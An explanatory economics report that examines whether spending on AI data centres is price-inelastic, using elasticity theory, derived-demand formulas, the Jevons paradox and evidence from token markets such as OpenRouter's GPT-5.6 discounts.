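# AI infrastructure spending: whether demand is price-inelastic, and what rising data-centre costs mean for the pace of AI scaling

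## What does it mean to call AI spending price-inelastic?

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres where companies build and run artificial-intelligence models, the chips and memory inside them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Much of the money comes from a few American companies that analysts call hyperscalers. The four largest are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and many counts also include Oracle. They build and buy capacity a whole campus at a time, as Saxena (2026) explained in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, and a single site can draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Accountants record most of this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. According to Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S.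 AI Capex Boom*, American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, for AI and all other uses, came to 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

So many companies were building at once that they drove up the price of what they were buying. In *Why AI Funding Is So Price-Insensitive* (2026), a Morgan Stanley podcast of 11 May, the bank's head of fixed income research, Andrew Sheets, said that over the previous year the price of copper had risen about 40%, gas turbines 50%, and memory between 150% and 300%. Borrowing had also become more expensive, yet the companies kept issuing debt at a record pace, and Morgan Stanley kept raising its forecasts of their investment. It expected large American technology companies to invest about $800 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure and triple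 the 2024 figure, and $1.1 trillion in 2027. By November its estimate for 2027 had reached about $1.66 trillion, according to *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026), though for a group that also included specialised data-centre operators. Sheets concluded that the investment might happen "almost whatever the cost", which he described with the economic term "inelastic".

Sheets reasoned that the companies regard AI as perhaps the most important technology in a decade, have the money and patience to wait for a return, and expect large gains for whoever masters it, even though nobody can yet name the winner. He thought this commitment would be good for growth and company earnings in 2026, but he also saw risks. The returns remain unknown. Buyers who tolerate high prices may push prices higher still, at a time when core inflation in the United States already exceeds the Federal Reserve's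 target. And if AI companies will borrow at almost any rate, other companies' borrowing costs may rise too.

### Elasticity and total spending

Sheets explained inelastic demand with electricity and concert tickets, for which people complain about the price and then pay it. The textbook concept is narrower. It goes back to Alfred Marshall, who in *Principles of Economics* (1890) called demand elastic or inelastic according to how much the amount bought changes with a given change in price. As a formula, with the sign reversed so that the result is positive:

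price elasticity of demand = − (percentage change in quantity bought) ÷ (percentage change in price)

Demand is inelastic when its price elasticity is below one and elastic when it is above one. Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, so a price rise increases spending when demand is inelastic and reduces it when demand is elastic. Macmillan's *What the Price Elasticity of Demand Tells Us* uses the example of a bridge whose toll rises from $0.90 to $1.10, or 20% measured against the midpoint of the two prices. If daily crossings fall by 10%, from 1,050 to 950, the elasticity is 0.5 and drivers' total spending rises from $945 to $1,045. If crossings fall by 40%, from 1,200 to 800, the elasticity is 2 and spending falls from $1,080 to $880. If crossings fall by 20%, from 1,100 to 900, the elasticity is one and spending stays at $990.

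When demand is price-inelastic, a price rise still makes buyers purchase less, but they spend more in total. With memory prices up 150%, the low end of Sheets's range, and an assumed elasticity of 0.5 over the whole rise, buyers would spend 58% more on memory and get 37% less of it. Spending figures alone would therefore make demand look as if it were booming.

Hyperscalers announce their spending plans in dollars. Alphabet, for example, raised its capex guidance to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Mint's *Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet earnings reveal the next challenge* (2026). A company that spent exactly such a fixed sum whatever components cost would look indifferent to price, but its elasticity would be one, because each price increase would proportionally reduce the quantity it bought. Steady spending as prices rise is therefore weaker evidence of inelasticity than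 it sounds. Rising spending is better evidence, but only if nothing else has changed in the meantime, and Marshall warned that over any period long enough to yield good statistics "other things seldom are equal".

He also said that demand tends to be inelastic for absolute necessities and for luxuries of the rich that take up little of their income. Sheets's electricity is a necessity. AI investment doesn't fit either category well, partly because it takes up so much of the buyers' income. ICICI Bank forecast that the five hyperscalers' capex would reach 90% of their operating cash flow in 2026, as NDTV Profit reported in *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). If their demand is inelastic, it must be because they see the spending as close to a necessity, believing that a company without enough computing capacity will lose its place in the industry.

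### Four markets under one name

"Demand for AI" covers at least four kinds of purchase, each with its own buyers, sellers and price.

| Market | Buyers | Sellers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | People and companies that use AI models | AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic; cloud companies that offer models | Dollars per million tokens, or a subscription |
| Compute | AI companies and other businesses that train or run models | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Dollars per chip-hour, often under a contract of several years |
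| Components | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, and AI companies that build for themselves | Makers of chips, memory, turbines and other equipment; copper producers | Dollars per chip, per kilowatt or per tonne |
| Capital | The same builders, as borrowers | Bond investors, banks and private credit funds | The interest rate |

A token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads or writes. Sellers measure business use in tokens. Spending per employee is still small. In another Morgan Stanley podcast, *Blind Spots in the AI Infrastructure Selloff* (2026), Stephen Byrd said in July 2026 that token spending for the median employee of a large company was under $11 a month. Byrd argued that spending had room to grow, because a workplace task that costs an employer $2 to $5 to run through a model could save $55. Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the payments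 company Ramp, was less optimistic, telling Fortune (2026) in September that buyers were beginning to treat tokens as a commodity, interchangeable between sellers.

Compute means computing capacity or the work done with it, which the industry measures in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or, loosely, gigawatts of data centre. AI companies use it for training, which makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers over vast amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Some of this capacity comes from hyperscalers, under contracts as large as Oracle's $300 billion deal with OpenAI, described in TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains* (2026). Some comes from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Neoclouds took in more than $25 billion in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's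 *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), which attributes their growth to a shortage of capacity at the larger clouds. Klein observes that the AI laboratories are becoming hyperscalers themselves, and a laboratory that builds its own data centre stops buying compute and instead competes with other buyers for components.

That queue includes companies with no part in the AI build-out. Mint reported that Apple flagged sharply rising memory prices in the summer of 2026, because phone makers and cloud companies want some of the same parts. *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”* (Zhang, 2026), an account of Morgan Stanley's research on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, names four very large sellers, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, that collect most of the money spent on chips, memory and networking. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the five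 hyperscalers and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom had promised to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory and networking gear. A company that has signed such a contract will keep paying for a while even if it thinks the price is too high, so its response to a price rise this year may be a poor guide to its response over five years.

Buyers differ most in the market for capital. Sheets was referring to large technology companies, most of which have strong credit. Zhang reports that cloud companies with lower credit ratings are more sensitive to the cost of finance. Analysts at the rating agency Moody's, quoted in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), expect that more expensive finance could eventually restrain spending, above all at the companies with the least financial flexibility. A single elasticity for "AI borrowers" would average companies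 as different as Microsoft and a neocloud that has no tenants yet.

Money links the four markets. A company buys chips because it hopes to sell what they produce, so its demand for chips is a derived demand. Marshall concluded that, in the long run, the price a manufacturer can afford to pay for an input depends on what consumers will pay for the product. Speculation can weaken this link for years without eliminating it. Morgan Stanley has warned, as Fortune reported, that up to $300 billion of bonds behind neocloud construction could be vulnerable if token prices do not keep up. A change in token prices would then affect bondholders through the market for compute.

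### The Jevons paradox

Those who expect the build-out to continue often cite a second economic argument, which is hard to reconcile with the first. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, rather than make it last longer as people hoped. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and new capital enters the trade. The price of iron falls and people buy more of it, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficient ones save. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, and that their total consumption had then grown tenfold. (Iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold, and lower coal costs per ton can hardly explain all of that.) Economists now use the term Jevons paradox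 for cases where using a resource more efficiently raises its total use.

The AI version replaces coal with compute. Byrd used it to answer investors who feared that efficient models would shrink demand for data centres, arguing that lower costs bring in more users, encourage each of them to use AI more often and make complicated applications worth running. Figures from the consultancy Bain, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, seem to fit this pattern. The cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, so total spending multiplied by about 2.75. Bain's analysts attribute part of the growth to better models and to software agents that use more tokens per request, so the product changed as well as its price.

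The paradox depends on elastic demand. Suppose engineers double the work a unit of compute can do, and the price of that work halves. With an elasticity of 2, users buy four times as much work, and supplying it takes twice as much compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 1.4 times as much, and the compute needed falls by 29%. Marshall added that demand which is elastic when the price falls is also elastic when it rises. Anyone who argues that a lower price for AI would greatly increase sales must therefore accept that, in the same market and at about the same price, an increase would greatly reduce them.

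Sheets and Byrd can still both be right, because Byrd was talking about what users buy and Sheets about what builders buy. Suppose memory makes up a tenth of the cost of serving a token, sellers pass every cost on to users, and users' elasticity is 2. If memory doubles in price, tokens become 10% more expensive, users buy about 17% fewer of them, and builders need about 17% less memory. That is a very inelastic response to a doubling of price, even though the final customers are highly price-sensitive. It depends on memory being a small share of the total cost, so it doesn't hold when all costs rise together, and Sheets's list included copper, turbines, memory and debt. If all the costs doubled, tokens would double in price, use would fall by three-quarters and total spending would halve.

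### From inelastic demand to continued scaling

In AI, scaling means training and running models with ever more compute. Whether Sheets's figures show that scaling will continue depends on several questions, and answering "yes" to one does not answer the next.

Buyers in 2026 may have disregarded price, or they may have wanted more capacity at every price, so that growth in demand hid their response to price. Either way, their plans ultimately depend on revenue from users. How do those users respond when token prices change, and do the companies that build or rent compute cut back, delay or switch suppliers when their own costs rise?

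The amount of computing capacity companies get depends on its price as well as on how much they spend. Morgan Stanley's May forecasts imply about 38% more investment in 2027 than in 2026. If a unit of capacity became 20% more expensive over that year, the money would buy only about 15% more capacity. If it became 38% more expensive, the money would buy no more capacity than in 2026. However, newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so computation may still get cheaper if that improvement outweighs the rise in data-centre costs.

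Supply can limit construction even when buyers are insensitive to price. A buyer willing to pay any price for a turbine still has to wait if the maker has sold out, and that willingness only raises the price. Ariana Salvatore, who heads public policy research at Morgan Stanley, made a similar distinction in July when she described local opposition to data centres as mainly a risk to supply, with little effect on the demand for compute. It is uncertain how far power, permits and equipment can hold construction back while demand stays strong, and how long lenders and shareholders will supply the money, given that the spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' cash flow.

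Only part of the new capacity goes into training and research, and the rest serves users. The remaining questions are how large the first part is and how much AI progress would slow if it grew more slowly, given that better algorithms also let researchers get more out of the same chips.

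## Do rising prices and rising spending prove that demand is inelastic?

Prices and spending, the two trends behind Sheets's conclusion, can both rise even if buyers are very sensitive to price, as long as they want far more capacity than a year earlier. A higher price moves buyers along their demand curve to a smaller quantity. Better models, more customers or fear of a rival can shift the whole curve, so that buyers want more at every price. When demand shifts outward and suppliers cannot expand fast enough, price and quantity rise together, whatever the elasticity. Sheets attributed the higher component prices to several large companies building at the same time, which is a demand shift.

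### One set of figures, many elasticities

A simple demand curve makes the difficulty exact:

Q = A × P^(−e)

In the demand equation Q = A × P^(−e), Q is the quantity that buyers take, P is the price, e is the price elasticity, and A is the strength of demand, which sets how much buyers want at any given price. If the price of data-centre capacity rises by 20% in a year and the quantity rises by 60%, spending rises by 92%, close to the near-doubling that Morgan Stanley expected for 2026. Dividing the second year's equation by the first year's gives 1.6 = (growth factor of A) × 1.2^(−e), which has two unknowns. An elasticity of 0.5 fits if A grew by a factor of 1.6 × 1.2^0.5, or about 1.75. An elasticity of 1.5 fits equally well if A grew by a factor of 1.6 × 1.2^1.5, or about 2.10.

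The choice between them matters as soon as demand stops growing. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if the price then rose by another 20%.

| Elasticity | Growth in demand at unchanged prices that fits the figures | Later change in quantity | Later change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | +20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | −9% | +10% |
| 1 | 92% | −17% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 110% | −24% | −9% |

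If the elasticity is one, the formula implies that demand at unchanged prices grew by 92%, exactly as much as spending. When prices have risen, demand is inelastic only if purchases at the old prices would have grown by a smaller percentage than spending did. Calling the 2026 build-out inelastic therefore requires evidence that the companies would have expanded by less than 92% at 2025 prices. Spending figures can't provide that evidence, and neither can the reasons Sheets gave, such as the importance of the technology and the companies' wealth. Those reasons could explain large growth in demand at unchanged prices (A) as easily as a low elasticity (e).

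Economists ran into this problem in 1914, when Henry Moore published a "law of demand" for pig iron in which the price rose as the quantity rose. A year later, the economist Philip Wright pointed out that Moore might have found the supply curve instead, because shifts in demand move price and quantity along the supply curve (Stock and Trebbi, 2003, *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?*). A chart of memory prices against memory purchases during the AI boom could slope upward for the same reason. In the example above, if supply conditions did not change, the elasticity of supply is about 2.6, but the elasticity of demand cannot be estimated from the figures.

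Wright published a remedy in 1928, in an appendix to a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. To measure demand, he looked for outside factors, such as crop yields, that "affect cost conditions without affecting demand conditions". If a poor flax harvest makes flaxseed 10% more expensive and buyers take 4% less of it, the elasticity is 0.4, because the weather did not change how much flaxseed they wanted at each price. Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2025), in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*, give the general rule, which is to divide the change in quantity associated with the outside factor by the associated change in price. Demand may shift for other reasons during the same period, provided that those shifts are unrelated to the outside factor. They also mention a weaker method, in which knowing the direction of the shifts puts limits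 on the elasticity. That would not help much here, because everyone already agrees that demand for AI capacity grew, and every row of the table includes growing demand.

### Copper, turbines and the whole data centre

Suppose someone used Wright's method to show that builders barely respond to the price of copper. If copper, like memory in the earlier example, is only a small part of a data centre's total cost, we still couldn't infer much about how builders respond to the price of the whole data centre.

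Marshall used a plasterers' strike to illustrate four conditions under which a shortage of an input can raise its price steeply. The input must be essential, with no good substitute at a moderate price. Demand for the finished product must itself be inelastic. The input must account for only a small part of the product's total cost. Finally, a small fall in output must make suppliers of the other inputs accept much lower prices, which leaves more money to pay for the scarce one.

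The economist John Hicks turned these conditions into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a short version for the case where builders can get as much as they like of the other inputs at unchanged prices:

elasticity of demand for the input = s + k × (E − s)

In this formula, k is the input's share of total cost, E is the price elasticity of the finished product, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily builders replace the input with others when its relative price rises. If every data centre needs the same amount of copper, s is zero and the formula simplifies to k × E.

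The next table applies that fixed-proportions rule to buyers who are quite sensitive to the price of a whole data centre, with an elasticity of 1.5. The cost shares are illustrative round numbers, but the increases for copper and turbines are the ones Sheets reported.

| What becomes more expensive | Share of cost | Price rise | Rise in the cost of a data centre | Fall in data centres bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
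| Copper | 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Gas turbines | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 50% | 50% | 46% |

Nobody would notice a fall of 0.6% in a market where construction is growing by tens of per cent a year. These builders would cut their purchases almost in half if the price of everything they buy rose by 50%, but someone watching only the copper market would conclude that they will pay any price.

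A shortage of other components makes copper an even worse guide. If the makers of those components cannot easily change their output, a drop in construction lowers their prices, which offsets part of the builder's higher copper cost, as in Marshall's fourth condition. The response to copper prices is then smaller than k × E.

Substitution makes demand more elastic. If builders can replace some turbines with grid connections or other generators, and the elasticity of substitution, s, is 0.5, the elasticity of demand for turbines rises from 0.075 to 0.55. According to Chirinko and Mallick, Hicks's formula also shows that a small cost share lowers an input's elasticity only when the finished product's elasticity is greater than the elasticity of substitution. They also corrected the formula, because Hicks had treated the cost share as constant when it generally changes with relative prices.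 For memory the correction could be large. Murray (2026), in *Is AI infrastructure spending sustainable?*, reports that prices of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rose by more than 1,700% between the start of 2025 and late April 2026, though he calls this a somewhat extreme example. If memory began at 5% of the cost of a data centre and builders paid that full increase without using any less, the total cost would rise by 85% and memory would make up nearly half of it.

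Marshall warned that his derived demand curve is valid only when the analyst isolates a single input and nothing else disturbs the market. Those conditions did not hold in 2026. To test demand for data centres, an analyst would need to know how much the overall cost of a data centre rose. Calculating that from component prices requires each component's share of the cost.

### A demand curve with a kink

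Optimists about AI often claim both that expensive compute will not reduce its use and that cheap compute will greatly expand it, which conflict if the demand curve is smooth. In *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist* (2026), David Eiswert, a portfolio manager at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, drew a demand curve for AI compute on which both can be true. It bends at a threshold price, $35 in his example. Above the threshold, demand is relatively inelastic because businesses and strategic users treat AI as critical whatever it costs. Below it, the curve is nearly horizontal because experiments, new applications and companies' own training runs become worthwhile. He argued that prices had held up despite enormous growth in capacity because new users absorb any additional supply at a price just under the threshold.

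The name "kinked demand curve" comes from a theory that economists proposed in 1939 about the sales of one firm among a few competitors. In that theory, each firm keeps its price steady because it fears that rivals would match any cut, as Maskin and Tirole (1988) explain in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*. The older curve bends the opposite way from Eiswert's, because a price increase loses many customers and a cut gains few. Eiswert's footnote gives this older definition, but the theory doesn't support his curve, which needs evidence about users of AI.

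His chart is explicitly illustrative, so neither the threshold nor the slopes are estimates. The idea is reasonable, since a bank that runs fraud checks on a model will probably pay a higher price than a student trying out an app. But price limits vary among users, and adding up demand from thousands of them would tend to produce a gradual curve instead of a sharp bend.

Even if the demand curve bends, the bend reconciles the two claims only when the market is exactly at that point. Suppose critical users take 100 units at $35, and new capacity then brings the total to 160 units at a slightly lower price. The other 60 units go to users who joined because compute had become cheap enough. If higher costs then push the price to $40, those users leave, and a price rise of about 14% cuts total use by more than a third. The more the industry expands along the flat part of the curve, the more of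 its sales depend on users who would leave if prices rose.

Testing the curve would require data on how the same groups of customers behave at several prices on both sides of the supposed threshold, with service quality unchanged. If Eiswert is right, use should respond weakly to price changes above the threshold and strongly below it, and experiments should disappear before critical work does as prices rise. Steady prices during an expansion are not enough to confirm the threshold, because prices would also stay steady if a smooth demand curve shifted outward as fast as supply grew.

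### Contracts, half-built sites and redesign

Marshall also noted that his plasterers' strike was a short-period case. Given time, builders might find people outside the trade who could plaster tolerably well, and households might decide to have less plaster. Data-centre builders have similar options, but it takes time to redesign a server to use less memory or to move a project to a site with cheaper power, and signed contracts may commit them to the old design for years.

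Money already spent also delays the response to higher prices. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 billion from a campus that costs $45 billion (all amounts here are in today's money). After it has spent $35 billion, prices rise by half, so the remaining $10 billion of work now costs $15 billion. The company will finish the campus, since stopping would save $15 billion but give up $50 billion. If prices had risen by half before construction began, the whole project would have cost $67.5 billion and the company would not have started. Annual spending in the first year or two after a price rise therefore includes many projects that companies chose at older prices.

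If data-centre developers behave like other commercial developers, the effect of the 2026 price rises would show up first in abandoned plans and only later in capital expenditure. *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024) tracks American commercial construction projects through their phases. Planning times were long and varied widely, and developers abandoned nearly half of the projects in planning. They were less likely to abandon a project when property prices were rising, so the expected return affects which plans survive. Higher construction costs reduce that return, so they should make developers more likely to abandon plans.

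Expectations about future prices can even hide the short-run response to a price increase. A company that expects memory prices to keep rising has a reason to order next year's supply now. Its purchases then rise with the price, though over the two years it may buy less than it would have at lower prices.

Inelastic demand also tends not to last, because each price rise increases total spending and brings buyers closer to the limit of what they can finance. Eiswert argued in January 2026 that investing heavily is a hyperscaler's best strategy whatever its rivals do, and that the cycle could continue for two or three years before its first true test. By May his colleague Murray was reporting analyst estimates that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, could approach zero by early 2027. Murray did not doubt that they wanted to invest, but said investors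 were asking whether they could keep doing so. A company that has reached its spending limit can't spend more when prices rise, so its demand is no longer inelastic, even if it still wants the chips.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Wright's method requires an event that changes prices by affecting supply without also affecting demand. A fire at a memory factory would qualify. An American tariff on electrical transformers might too, especially if researchers could compare American builders with builders in a country that did not impose it. A chip export ban would not qualify if it led governments to finance more data centres at home, because that would raise demand.

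For some companies, the AI boom itself is a suitable event for measuring how demand responds to price. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, describes how AI data centres took up production capacity for memory, storage and processors, which raised prices for makers of personal computers and game consoles. Demand for consoles had not surged in the same way, so a fall in console makers' memory purchases would mostly reflect their response to price. It would provide little evidence about how hyperscalers respond, because their own demand caused the price increase.

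Sellers of AI services can run a cleaner test by offering a discount to randomly chosen customers and comparing their use with that of customers who pay the normal price. Both groups see the same new models in the same months, so a demand shift cannot explain the difference. The result may still exaggerate how much the whole market would respond, since some of the extra use will come from customers who switched from a competitor. Such tests are more practical for tokens than for gigawatt campuses, which a few companies negotiate one at a time. For campuses, the nearest equivalent might be comparing builders who fixed their memory prices before the increase with similar builders who did not, though those who signed early may have had the firmest plans.

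Of the available evidence, cancelled orders look most like a direct response to price, but they are easy to misread. Sims reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that between 30% and 50% of the American AI data centres planned for 2026 would open late or never. About 140 projects, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to start operating that year, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The estimate combines delays with cancellations, and the main causes were shortages of electrical equipment and power, so it mostly reflects limits on supply. Developers of ordinary commercial buildings also abandon nearly half of the projects they plan, so even a high cancellation rate would need to be compared with the normal rate.

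Individual projects also stall for different reasons. *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) links QTS's cancellation of its Digital Gateway project in Virginia to the difficulty of securing land, power and community support. *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026) reports that the developer Crusoe paused a planned data centre in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google. A lack of customers is a demand problem, but it is evidence about elasticity only if a lower price would have persuaded them to sign. The most informative cancellation would be by a buyer who could get the site, power and equipment but withdrew after the quoted price rose.

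## How do the users of AI models respond to price?

Token prices are easier to study than data-centre prices, because sellers publish them and can count what customers use each day. Much of the research relies on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*, OpenRouter passes on each model's price and adds a fee of about 5%. Its customers can easily compare prices and switch models with little technical work, so they probably respond to price faster than large companies with annual contracts.

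### The same model from different sellers

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful estimate, combining OpenRouter's records with data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides the effect of price in a simple comparison. To avoid this, the economists studied open-source models, which any company may run and sell. More than 20 companies sell some of these models, at prices that vary widely and change over time, so a customer can buy the same model from a cheaper seller. The method doesn't work for proprietary models, because their sellers all charge nearly the same price for a given model.

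Their equation, slightly simplified, is:

log(daily tokens) = −e × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum prompt length + fixed effects

The estimated price elasticity depends on which fixed effects are included. These are separate constants for each day, model or seller, and they remove anything that the observations in that group have in common. With a constant only for each day, the elasticity is 0.55, based on 32,539 observations. Adding a constant for each model, which removes stable differences in quality, raises it to 1.08. The preferred version has a constant for each model on each day and another for each pairing of model and seller. Its elasticity is 1.11, which means that a seller that cuts its price by 10% would sell about 12% more tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 and includes both inelastic and elastic demand.

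An elasticity of 1.11 would be just high enough for the Jevons paradox. But this figure describes one seller's customers, some of whom switched from other sellers. Suppose two sellers each handle 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 12 million tokens, of which 8 million come from its rival and 4 million are new. If both had made the same cut, the switching would have cancelled out and each would have gained only 4 million. Total use would have risen by 4%, a market-wide elasticity of about 0.4.

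The 8 million in this example is invented, but the direction holds generally, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide elasticity is substantially lower than 1.11 and leaves little room for a Jevons effect in the short run. They did not measure the market-wide elasticity. Their preferred equation has a constant for each model on each day, which absorbs any change in the model's total use, so the estimate depends only on how customers divide that use among sellers.

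There are also reasons to doubt the 1.11 estimate. OpenRouter customers can let its software choose the seller, partly on price, so some of the measured response is automatic. But 1.11 is surprisingly low for sellers of an identical product, perhaps because many customers don't reconsider their choice from day to day. In the Azure data, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with a single model.

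People who ignore this week's price change may still respond to a year of falling prices. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis accept this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, noting that firms take time to decide whether and how much to use AI. The abstract of the version published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 covers prices, competition and the differences between models but no longer mentions elasticities.

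### Why a chart of models is not a demand curve

A much lower figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens and fitted a line to each model's total use against its average price. On the fitted line, a model that cost 10% less had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which would be an elasticity of about 0.06. They concluded that demand is inelastic overall.

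A demand curve shows how much of one product people would buy at different prices, but each point on this chart is a different product. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, while the small open-source model Qwen 2 7B cost about 5 cents. Claude was 38 times as expensive and had about 9,000 times as much use. Developers wanted it because it could do more, and the chart does not separate the effect of capability from the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the elasticity nearly doubled when they compared each model only with itself.

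Aubakirova and colleagues say that they did not formally analyse causes. Their chart is still good evidence that a low price is not enough to attract users, since many models that cost a few cents have hardly any users. But it doesn't show how usage would change if Anthropic doubled the price of a given Claude model.

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student research report in NYU Stern's *Glucksman Fellow Research Papers*, tried to allow for quality while including proprietary models. In the weekly data, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026, the price of an individual model almost never changed, and such changes accounted for only 0.02% of all the variation in price. Lisk therefore grouped the models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, whose average prices moved more. But a group's average price also falls when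 customers choose a cheaper model within it, so some of the apparent price changes are caused by customers' responses to price.

To deal with this, Lisk used a version of Philip Wright's method, with the number and quality of competing products as the outside factors. These factors are less convincing than a bad flax harvest, because the method requires new competitors to affect a product's use only through its price and its position among similar products. Competitors may well have entered when and where they expected demand to grow.

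The resulting elasticity was 0.78, but it depends on how many potential customers are assumed to use something else or nothing at all. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the observed use. The elasticity becomes 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times the observed use, and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the elasticity has the wrong sign. The estimate therefore can't establish whether demand is elastic, and Lisk calls the exact level of price sensitivity suggestive. The estimate also can't measure how far lower prices expand the market, because the assumed market is a fixed multiple of observed use every week.

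Lisk's main finding is that customers were about 15 times more responsive to the prices of other products of the same kind, open-source or proprietary, than to the prices of the other kind. This ratio stayed similar when the assumed market size was reduced to 1.5 times observed use, but it too became unstable when the assumed size was increased. If the ratio is right, a company that finds a proprietary model too expensive will usually look for a cheaper proprietary one.

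### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Price cuts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. The family had three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability and price. They launched at $5, $2.50 and $1 per million input tokens, according to the blogger Simon Willison, with output tokens costing six times as much. On 27 July, less than three weeks after the launch, Terra and Luna became available through OpenRouter at half price. Three days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut its own prices for Luna by about 80% and Terra by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. With both reductions, Luna cost 90% less on OpenRouter than at launch and Terra 60% less, until the half-price offer ended on 14 August.

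OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the offer with the average from 8 to 26 July. The table adds the spending and elasticities that those figures imply at the full discounts.

| Model | Price cut | Tokens used, compared with before | Spending, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
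| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | None |

The elasticities (e) come from the demand curve Q = A × P^(−e), assuming that only price changed. Luna's price fell to a tenth of its earlier level and its use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level, so 13.8 = 0.1^(−e) and e is about 1.1. If use of Luna and Terra would have grown by 11% without a discount, as use of Sol did, Luna's elasticity barely changes and Terra's falls to about 1.8. Accounting for the smaller discounts in the first three days raises both estimates slightly.

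These numbers are probably strong evidence that demand for those two models on that website is elastic, but much weaker evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

OpenRouter dates the models' launch to 9 July, so the comparison period is their first two and a half weeks, when customers were still trying them out. Terra and Luna together had only 0.7% of the site's tokens then, and a small base makes it easy to grow by a large multiple. Sol was equally new and grew very little, which suggests that newness alone did not cause the surge. But Sol is an imperfect comparison, because some developers who would otherwise have chosen it may have chosen the discounted Terra instead, and a cheap model may gain customers at a different pace from an expensive one.

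The half-price offer also applied only to purchases through OpenRouter. A developer who already bought Luna directly from OpenAI could halve the bill by moving the same work to OpenRouter. OpenRouter would then record more tokens even though nobody was using AI more. Developers might also have moved work that can wait, such as sorting a large archive, into the discount period.

Terra and Luna gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's tokens, while OpenAI's competitors lost 5.3 points, about three-quarters of that gain. This doesn't show that most of the extra use came from competitors, because their use can grow even as their share falls. OpenRouter reported that OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%. If "nearly doubled" means 1.9 times, total use on the site grew by about 9% and competitors' use by about 3%.

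How much of OpenAI's gain was new use depends on what would have happened without the discounts. If rivals would have grown by 3% anyway, the discounts took nothing from them, so all of the additional OpenAI use was new to the site. But OpenRouter was already growing quickly, and at the average pace in Lisk's data, total use would have risen by about 12% between the two periods without any discounts, more than it actually did. In that case, the discounts only changed which models people used. OpenRouter's figures are compatible with both explanations, so a market-wide elasticity can't be calculated from them.

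Earlier launches provide some evidence that cheap models create new use. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, inexpensive programming model that was free in at least one popular coding tool. Within a week it gained a large share of OpenRouter's use, yet use of the other leading models stayed on trend, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that the new model had enlarged the market. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that Fradkin and his co-authors found more generally that demand for new models rarely comes from users of another company's models. That makes it less likely that the GPT-5.6 discounts only moved customers from one company to another, though a launch and a 90% price cut may attract different people.

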